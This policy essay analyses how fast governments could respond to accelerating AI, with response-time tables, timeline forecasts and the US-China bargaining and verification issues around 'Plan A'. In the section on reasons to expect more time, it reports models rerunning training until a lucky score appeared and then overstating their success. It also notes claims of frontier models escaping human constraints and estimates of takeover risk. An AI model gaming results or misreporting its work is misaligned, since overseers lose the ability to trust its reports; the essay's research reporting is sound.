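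Even specialists find changes in AI hard to notice. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours, and within weeks a new model reached about 12. In March she called her forecast "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The measurement of the new model was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

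### How long do orders, rules, laws and treaties take?

An emergency order can take effect in days if a law already supports it. The grounding took effect that quickly, and so did the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, which ended within three weeks.

Regulations usually take more than a year. Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023. The Treasury Department published its final rule in October 2024, and companies had to comply from January 2, 2025, almost 17 months after the order.

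How long a statute takes depends mostly on how long Congress needs to agree. Senators introduced a bill to subsidize American chip factories in June 2020, and a version of it became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The Commerce Department finalized its first award to a chipmaker in September 2024. The process took more than four years, even though both parties supported the idea and the companies wanted the money.

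Treaties vary even more in how long they take. The United States and Russia agreed to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009, and it entered into force 22 months later, in February 2011. In 1963 the Limited Test Ban Treaty took only 87 days from the opening of the final talks to its entry into force, but the governments had been discussing a ban since the 1950s. They already knew where they disagreed, and the final version left out the hardest issue, underground tests.

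### What the pandemic showed about speed

China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and Trump declared a national emergency 73 days later. The government then moved quickly. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a relief bill that grew to about $2.2 trillion, on March 19, 2020. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and Trump signed it on March 27. The first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later.

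In May the administration launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and supply vaccines. It paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, so trials and production could run at the same time. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the first vaccine on December 11, seven months after the launch, although vaccines had normally taken years.

Even so, some steps moved at their usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but states and pharmacies had given fewer than 3 million doses by then.

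Both programs mostly gave out money, which may be easier than restraining companies. People who receive a payment rarely sue to stop it, and the cost is spread over all taxpayers. Officials can also correct many mistakes afterwards. The Treasury sent about $1.4 billion in relief payments to dead people, which was embarrassing but didn't endanger the program.

The government had much more trouble when it tried to impose requirements on employers. In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with at least 100 workers would have to make them get vaccinated or tested regularly. The Labor Department issued an emergency rule in November, an appeals court suspended it within days, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

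The grounding of the 737 MAX shows that the government can restrain companies quickly if it has clear legal authority and the danger is obvious. A president who wanted to halt AI training would have neither until something went badly wrong. A president in a hurry could more easily fund defenses, such as repairs to the software that hospitals and power companies use. That would reduce the harm from a dangerous model but would not slow AI development.

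### How much changes during a response?

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and a government needs *T* months to respond. When the response takes effect, the capability will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times the level officials first noticed. The table uses three possible doubling times from one study of AI research.

| Response time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
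| 30 days | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.15 times |
| One year | 16 times | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| 17 months, as for the investment rule | about 50 times | about 11 times | 2.2 times |
| Until the January 2029 inauguration | about 360 times | about 34 times | 3.4 times |

The last row counts from early December 2026. With a three-month doubling time, each month saved at any stage lowers the level the response must deal with by about a fifth. Signing an order in one day instead of two therefore does very little if officials took five months to notice the problem.

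The three doubling times come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next one. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

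By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. If the doubling time were 1.7 months, the figure for January 2029 would be about 33,000, which is mainly a reason not to extrapolate that far.

The fast trend covers less than a year, and before it the doubling time was 14 months. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but the results themselves have improved more slowly. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified included a newly invented component, although none of the human submissions did either. If further progress requires original ideas, it may slow.

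The tasks are also easier to measure than most research. A model gets a reliable score within minutes, and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. In other ways, the results may understate what models can do. An Opus 5.5 run cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a larger budget might improve its results, and companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill.

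The trend is even less useful to a president for predicting effects on society. Halving the computing a model needs for its experiments doesn't double the number of people put out of work or banks hacked, because those effects also depend on who can use the model, what it costs and how well people have prepared. The 360-fold figure is therefore a poor forecast of danger in 2029, but it shows how quickly a model's abilities could make a decision out of date.

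### The case for a compressed timetable

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

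Technology could speed up while people still needed as long as they do now to think, talk and learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century of change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice, and institutions would still have fixed schedules.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on AI itself. If AI did all AI research, returns to research effort stayed at the central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. At that pace, while a government spent 17 months writing a rule, AI would advance by the equivalent of 14 years at today's rate. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

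There is some evidence that an acceleration has begun. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually extensive access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers.

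Some forecasters moved their predictions earlier as a result. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A government would have trouble planning around forecasts that move by a year or more in three months, even if the evidence justifies the change.

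### Reasons to expect more time

AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test of whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips and told them to invent a better way to train a model. The researchers compared the results with a human-devised method published too recently for either model to have seen.

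GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that overstated their success. Newer models that probably had information about the human method still couldn't match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been "exceptionally fast."

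METR found similar weaknesses when it expanded its own tests in November, two weeks after its Anthropic report. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but when it designed evaluations for METR's staff, they judged none of them useful. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI uses its models internally. The estimates implied that AI could reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completed in practice.

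These findings don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. If people choose the ideas and AI does most of the coding, a company can move twice as fast and still need its researchers. The government would then have half as long to respond to each advance, even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

Others expect the whole process to take much longer. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, published on November 27, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Richard Ngo, whose criticisms are discussed in a later section, also doubts the transition will be so fast.

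*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a more general reason for slower progress. A clever researcher can choose better laboratory experiments but cannot make each one run faster. In Luuk's model, a researcher recognizes a productive idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of ideas are productive. The chance of picking a productive idea is β + (1 − β)*r*. A perfect researcher (β = 1) is at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and the advantage is much smaller if good ideas are common. In simulations where each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, even the perfect researcher needed almost 100 times as long to finish.

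This result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. In practice, a better researcher might find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Luuk also accepts that the argument is weakest in digital fields, which include most AI research. It is stronger for the effects that a government may worry about later, such as new drugs, weapons or factories, because somebody has to make and test physical things. Long training runs also limit AI research somewhat, though companies can improve existing models between runs.

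### Should a government act before it knows?

A government that waits for this disagreement to end may wait too long. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," but by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples was an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' worst problem was the dust from unpaved roads. Decades later people understood the real problems much better, but they had already built their cities around cars.

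A government that acts early on AI has to rely on evidence as mixed as Epoch AI's test and METR's redacted report. If it waits too long, it will face richer companies, agencies that rely on the companies' models, and copies of models that nobody can recall. The time it has in between depends on how fast AI capability doubles. Suppose the evidence becomes convincing at one level of capability, and governments lose most of their leverage at eight times that level, though nobody knows the real ratio. The three doublings in between would take nine months if capability doubled every three months, and more than three and a half years if it doubled every 14.6 months. A rule that took 17 months would be in time in the slower case but eight months late in the faster one.

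Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, because a government can make them on weaker evidence. For example, it could require companies to report how much of their research AI does. These reports would let officials notice an acceleration months earlier, and if there was no acceleration, the government could drop the requirement and the companies would have lost some staff time. Chan and colleagues recommend such reports and also want companies to disclose how they divide spending among researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help show whether an explosion is possible. A long halt to training needs stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could delay useful products and put American companies behind foreign rivals.

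### Would the next president arrive in time?

The first presidential primaries are due in early 2028. Voters choose the next president on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office on January 20, 2029. Whether the election comes in time to matter depends on which forecast is right.

| Forecast | Date | Who would be president |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, according to Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | Trump, before the first primaries |
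| Superintelligence, if TasteVal's fast trend continues and applies to leading companies | Late 2028 | Trump, between the election and the inauguration |
| Superintelligence, according to the same model without TasteVal's trend | Mid-2030 | The winner in 2028, in the second year of the term |
| Full automation, according to Erdil | 2040 | The winner in 2036 |

The forecasts describe different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. The second and third are median dates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Jaffe and Sherburn got the second by putting their own trend into the model, and they call the result a naive extrapolation.

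If Lifland and colleagues are right, Trump and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 will make the first important decisions. In *AI 2040*, a new president starts negotiating with China in 2029. On that forecast, this would be at least a year after AI had overtaken human researchers. The presidential campaign could still matter before then, because candidates will be hiring advisers and taking positions on AI during 2027. If Vance runs, he could also press for a change of policy while still vice president.

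If the decisive moment comes in late 2028, it could fall during the 74 days between the election and the inauguration. Only the departing president would have the legal authority to act then, but might have much less political support than the president-elect. If AI's efficiency at research doubled every three months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during those weeks. The new president would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm many of the officials who would carry out any decision.

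On a 2030 timetable, the 2028 election could matter a great deal. The winner would have about 17 months to act after the inauguration. That is enough time for an emergency order or a quick statute, and barely enough for a rule like the one on investment, but too little for a treaty that takes as long as New START, which took 22 months. On Erdil's median forecast, voters would choose a president three times before full automation, and Congress could pass a law, see how it worked and replace it.

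## How far do rival governments limit what any leader can do?

A president who has enough time to restrain AI companies may still decide not to. If American companies paused to make AI safer while Chinese companies continued, China could take the lead with models that the US government can't control. Trump gave a version of this reason when he canceled the AI order in May 2026, and a president who feared AI much more than he does would have to consider it too.

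### How much delay does a lead allow?

If the US paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence.

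The size of the American lead limits the total delay, whether a president stops development or slows it. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both normally advance at the same pace. If the American companies stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they work at half speed, China catches up in a year, but the American companies do only six months of work in that year, so the delay is still six months. A 90-day halt to training would use up half the lead.

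A president can prolong a slowdown by slowing China as well. If chip controls held Chinese companies to 80% of their normal pace, American companies could also slow to 80% indefinitely without losing any of their lead. The lead would also last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American ones, because they would have less to copy during a pause.

But the lead may shrink before a president needs it. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, says the gap keeps narrowing and points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. American companies have their own reasons to stress the Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they were questioning him about a privacy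 scandal. A president would therefore want an estimate of the lead from someone who doesn't gain by understating it.

A president would have less to fear from a pause if Chinese leaders also wanted one. Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) argues that people who want a slowdown need to make China "properly scared." When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, he asked to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson, *AIpocalypse Now*, 2026). The two governments are much like two companies that would both slow down if each were sure the other would too, except that nobody can fine a government for racing. Each therefore has to be able to check what the other is doing.

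Chatham House, a British think tank, says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors focus on chips instead, locating them and checking whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Their proposed agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that, so China would have to give up training models it could already build. Good inspections could assure China that the United States was accepting the same limit, but China would still have to want the agreement.

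A rival can also make it harder for a president to race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This could work while training takes many thousands of chips in places spies can find, but it would become less stable if projects were easier to hide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

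### Do leaders with fewer constraints steer more?

Xi Jinping, China's leader, faces the same problem, since a Chinese pause would help American companies. But at home no independent court or opposition party can stop him, so he seems able to steer AI more than a US president can.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested a broader version of this idea by asking whether national leaders affect economic growth. The economy also affects who stays in power, so they studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, which have little to do with the state of the economy. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data.

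For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They asked whether growth changed more than it normally did in that country. Their measure, *J*, would average 1 if leaders made no difference, and it came to 1.31. In simplified form, *J* = 1 + 5*θ*²/*σ*², where *σ* is the usual variation in annual growth (about 6 percentage points) and *θ* is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. Solving for *θ* gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect. The evidence is moderately strong. If leaders had no effect, one test would give a result like this about 6% of the time and another about 2%.

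The difference between political systems was larger:

| | Deaths | *J* | Effect of a leader one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All leaders** | 57 | 1.31 | 1.5 points of growth a year |
| **Autocracies** | 29 | 1.62 | 2.1 points |
| **Democracies** | 22 | 1.00 | None detected |

(Six of the deaths don't appear in either of the last two rows.)

These results support the idea that leaders with fewer constraints can change more, for better or worse. Jones and Olken note that democracy might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death. Easterly and Pennings later found in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, so it is hard to tell good leaders from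 bad ones even afterwards.

Leaders of democracies may still have influence despite this result, because the method detects a leader's influence only if the successor does something different. When a US president dies, the vice president who takes over is usually from the same party and keeps many of the same advisers. Jones and Olken also found no effect in the poorest countries, possibly because their governments were too weak to carry out what a leader wanted. An autocrat who wants to steer AI also needs a government that can carry out decisions.

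It is unclear which of these groups is most relevant to China. Among the autocracies, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for nine leaders who ruled without political parties, but detected none for 15 whose countries had them. China has a powerful ruling party, which suggests that Xi might matter less than he seems to. But Mao Zedong led the same party, and growth rose from an average of 1.7% a year under him to 5.9% after his death, one of the study's most dramatic examples. A party can constrain its leader or carry out his wishes. Economic growth is also only a rough guide to how much a leader could change AI.

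### How China's leaders govern AI

Chinese officials can stop a company quickly. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

China does not yet have a national law on AI. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. The justice minister had already said in the spring that work on AI legislation would speed up that year, so the announcement shows that the leadership wants a law but not when it will have one.

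China's market regulator has led the development of 78 international technical standards on AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Most cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The standards may influence how other countries use AI, but they do little to limit how capable a model can become.

The clearest sign of concern about superintelligence came on November 16, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet,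 according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

This warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan wants humans to keep control of AI but doesn't call for slowing it down, and wants industry to have room to experiment. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, an American president who wanted to discuss the danger could now quote a Party journal to Chinese officials.

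Chinese leaders also face limits. They need advanced chips that the United States restricts, and they want AI to support economic growth. The leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so Xi could not recall existing models even if he stopped new releases. Some of these companies are aiming for the kind of AI that Qing Yuan warns about. jacquesthibs reports that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training." An order to slow down would therefore have drawbacks in China too, although fewer people could openly resist it.

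### Would both governments accept Plan A?

The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* called the pledge terse but striking. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent added that both wanted people involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting gave little more detail.

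Plan A would go much further, with foreign inspectors and shared limits on AI. Friedman argues that a common danger does not by itself create terms both sides can accept. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. But if the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to keep China weak.

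A hypothetical example shows when a common danger would be enough to make a deal possible. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 points and the loser nothing, but neither gets anything if the race ends in disaster. A deal has a 10% risk of disaster, so on average it leaves 90 points to divide. The United States thinks it has a 75% chance of winning the race, while China puts its own chance at 50%. Each side insists on at least as many points as it expects from racing.

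| Risk of disaster in a race | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Total, compared with 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 60 | 40 | 100, so no deal |
| **40%** | 45 | 30 | 75, so a deal is possible |

At a 20% risk the two sides want more than the deal can provide, even though both would be safer with it. A deal becomes possible once both put the risk above 28%. So Friedman is right that a shared danger may not be enough to produce a deal, but a large one can make a deal possible despite quite a serious disagreement about who is ahead.

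It also matters whether China thinks it is losing. If China accepted the American estimate and put its own chance at 25%, it would settle for 20 points at the lower risk, so a deal would be possible at that risk level too. This is the logic behind Scott Alexander's claim in *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie would suit China because it is currently behind.

A critic on the forum LessWrong doubts that China sees its position that way. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months but points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising power might not believe that a gap of a few months in AI could be fatal. Kokotajlo conceded that such a view would seriously weaken China's reason to want a deal. But if China was catching up, the United States would have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind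 generally gains more from a tie.

Friedman's other objection is harder to answer with evidence about who is ahead. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to change their minds once they understand what superintelligence could do. Friedman thinks they might understand this and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. The Party sees technological independence as essential to its security.

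The bargain could also break down later. As Chinese companies caught up under Plan A, the United States would expect to do worse if the race resumed. In the example with a 40% risk, if the American chance of winning fell from 75% to 50%, the least the United States would accept would fall from 45 points to 30. China could then demand better terms, and American negotiators would know this before they signed.

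### Who would settle disputes?

The same LessWrong critic says that Plan A contains only half of a deal. Plan A explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor each other's data centers and could destroy each other's computing power, but it gives no procedure for deciding what kinds of AI training to allow. In the scenario, countries prohibit a practice if most of them think it unsafe, with more powerful countries counting for more. The critic considers this close to having no agreement, because a treaty is meant to settle some questions by rules instead of threats.

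Suppose China thinks a new American training method is dangerous and the United States disagrees. If talks fail, China can give in or disable American data centers, and the United States can then do the same to China's. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence that a training method is dangerous might be a report from experts who disagree with one another. Each government would also worry that the other might disable its data centers over something unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute.

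Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose a better system, which the team would gladly adopt if it worked. Even if governments had to work out each case as it arose, he argued, open research and the mutual threat to computing power would be much better than the present situation. The critic answered that the missing procedure would make leaders less likely to sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in return for protection from an uncertain one.

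In his reply, Kokotajlo gives a reason to prefer Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but he doesn't explain why two suspicious governments would agree to it. Rivals have managed without a neutral judge before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to privately discuss suspected violations of their arms agreements. It had no way to break a tie, but either country could leave the missile defense treaty on six months' notice. A similar commission could give Plan A's members a way to raise disputes before using the switches, though those disputes would cover far more than numbers of missiles.

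Several analysts favor starting with more limited cooperation. Friedman suggests limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and outside help with disputes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain unrealistic and undesirable but favors talks confined to the most extreme risks, which Chinese researchers have begun testing for. Qing Yuan wants to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and blames repeated export controls for the lack of trust on more sensitive ones. Cooperation on disaster relief might improve relations, but neither government would learn from it what was happening in the other's data centers. Carnegie's approach therefore seems more useful to a president worried about the next two years.

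### What other countries control

Scher and colleagues expect that even if the United States and China reached an agreement, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covered it too. They think most governments would join in return for security and access to AI, and that the two powers could sanction the rest.

A few countries have more leverage because they supply the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korea supplies most of the fast memory, and Japan makes important chemicals and equipment. Together, these countries could slow both American and Chinese companies by withholding supplies.

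Alexander assumes that the United States and China could simply instruct the chipmakers, but this depends on the factories being in those two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes." Recent experience suggests that US allies are more independent than that. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and wanted the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both did, but the Dutch rules took effect only in September 2023, almost 11 months later. Friedman expects such countries to ask for security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology in return for their help. Taiwan would find it especially hard to refuse, because the United States supplies most of its weapons.

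The European Union can set conditions for selling in its large market. Its AI Act lets it fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company that wants European customers may find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere, which people call the "Brussels effect." Chatham House says this effect has yet to appear in AI, partly because Europe has few frontier developers and other governments worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Most large AI companies have accepted the EU's voluntary code, but a company can keep a new model out of Europe and still use it for research at home. Most of the powers available to a US president don't cover that use either.

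Countries with cheap electricity can also bargain over data centers. Zhou reports that OpenAI paused a project in northeast England in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States or Finland, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. A host government has little leverage while a company is choosing a site, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has spent billions of dollars on buildings and chips, the host can threaten to cut the power or insist on inspections.

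Plan A would give Canada and Mongolia a much larger role, as hosts of data centers that the United States and China could seize from each other. Friedman objects that this ignores what the host governments want. A Canadian prime minister might not let American troops take over a Chinese data center, and might ask for a great deal before allowing China to build one in Canada. But the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier under the plan, and Canada might accept the risk because it has no other obvious way to catch up.

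## Do the criticisms of decisive-leader scenarios hold?

Friedman complains that the AI Futures Project expects Canada, Mongolia and the United States to do whatever its plan requires. Several other critics doubt that real governments would behave as they do in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

### Would a willing president be enough?

In *AI 2040*, the whole country carries out Plan A once a president has chosen it. Friedman replies that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine." He argues that American law and property rights divide the powers needed for Plan A among Congress, the courts, overlapping agencies, the states and private owners, and that winning an election, even one about AI, doesn't bring all those powers under one person's control. If he is right, a president could want Plan A badly and still be unable to deliver it.

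Friedman adds that the authors treat state capacity as a reserve that a government can draw on once it is frightened enough. He thinks capacity varies by task. China is good at financing construction and directing companies, but poor at auditing independently and honestly disclosing anything that involves its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but it can't redirect companies quickly. Plan A requires each government to have the other's strengths as well as its own.

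Plan A does account for weak regulators. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that regulators are "just a few people" who may lack expertise, and that companies might buy or capture them. Partly for that reason, Plan A makes companies publish their research, so that outsiders can also notice a dangerous method. Friedman accepts that this would help with the shortage of knowledge. But an outsider who notices a dangerous training run still needs an official with the legal power to stop it.

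The AI Futures Project is too confident about the president's legal power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the president can "hijack a company using the DPA" whenever he pleases and can destroy its revenue with export controls. The export-control claim fits what happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but the Defense Production Act does not clearly let a president take over a company or retrain its models, and Hegseth's threat to use it never became an order. A commenter on the post objected that using such powers uses up political capital and that the government might lose in court. The project was describing the actual government here, so its belief in a commanding president isn't just a convenient assumption for fiction.

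1a3orn, the LessWrong critic who called Plan A half a deal, suggests why people find this assumption attractive. If you picture the government as a single unit, it is easy to want it to replace a messy system of competing companies. But the government has bad internal incentives of its own.

Fear does give governments some extra capacity to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to Covid, when governments closed businesses, handed out trillions in cash and imposed vaccine mandates, all of which would have sounded absurd a few months earlier. But these examples partly support Friedman, because the US government moved fastest where it already had both the administrative systems and the authority. It sent relief payments quickly because the tax agency already had most people's details, but its vaccine mandate for large employers failed in court.

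Plan A would have much less to build on. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet in the scenario, governments have accounted for nearly all the world's AI chips within about three years. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the monitoring technology, thinks it could be ready in one to two years. He may be right about the devices, but physical inspection also requires hiring inspectors and getting them the legal right to enter sites.

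So Friedman is right that things happen too easily in the story, but that doesn't show the plan is impossible. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that "fairly competent governments" would do something similar, and a president with a new statute and several years of hiring might manage much of it. But in the scenario, the president takes office only about a year before AI can automate coding, so an earlier president and Congress would have to start building the capacity.

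### Can a story test a plan if its authors control the politics?

The AI Futures Project says that writing out a plan as a detailed story exposes its weaknesses. Friedman answers that a story tests a plan only if the plan can fail in it. Plan A is most likely to fail in American politics, and the project decided beforehand that it wouldn't. He therefore thinks the story can't show whether the policy would survive the conditions that matter most.

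Alexander admits the assumption in *Introducing Plan A*, where he calls America wise "by narrative fiat." The story can still test the rest of the plan, just as an engineer can test the design of a bridge while assuming that somebody will pay for it. Friedman therefore goes too far if he means that the exercise tests nothing.

But Friedman is right that the authors assume much more than the initial decision. America also has to keep making good choices through two more presidential elections. The authors count on AI forecasts to keep voters and politicians choosing well. Forecasts might help people who disagree about a plan's consequences, but they would do little to sway a senator who understands the forecast and opposes the plan because a factory in the senator's state would close.

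A better test of Plan A would be a war game in which somebody plays the Senate or the next president, and the organizers accept the result if that player wrecks the agreement. Kokotajlo wants policymakers to use war games for superintelligence, and his example of good planning shows the danger of dismissing a result. He told Lawfare that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese commanders played out their plan as a war game. The person playing the Americans put a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The commanders dismissed this because they thought the Americans wouldn't know they were coming. Their plan depended on that assumption, and it was wrong.

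### Should advocates recommend something unlikely?

Kokotajlo also has a reply that doesn't depend on the story. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good," even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a recommendation must also be a forecast. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project made the slightly stronger claim that Plan A was "plausible enough to aim for."

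Whether a decisive-leader scenario is plausible enough to justify advocacy depends on what else advocates could do with their time. On Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D (the race) to Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by 0.47 percentage points, while moving it from Plan D to Plan C+ (domestic regulation) reduces the risk by 0.20. A campaign for Plan C+ would therefore reduce the risk more if the same effort moved more than 2.35 times as much probability.

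It might well do so, since domestic regulation doesn't require China's consent, but nobody has measured how much either campaign would achieve. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, as saying that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or low-quality implementation. If he is right, there is still a reason to campaign for Plan A, because getting only strict domestic rules would be a gain.

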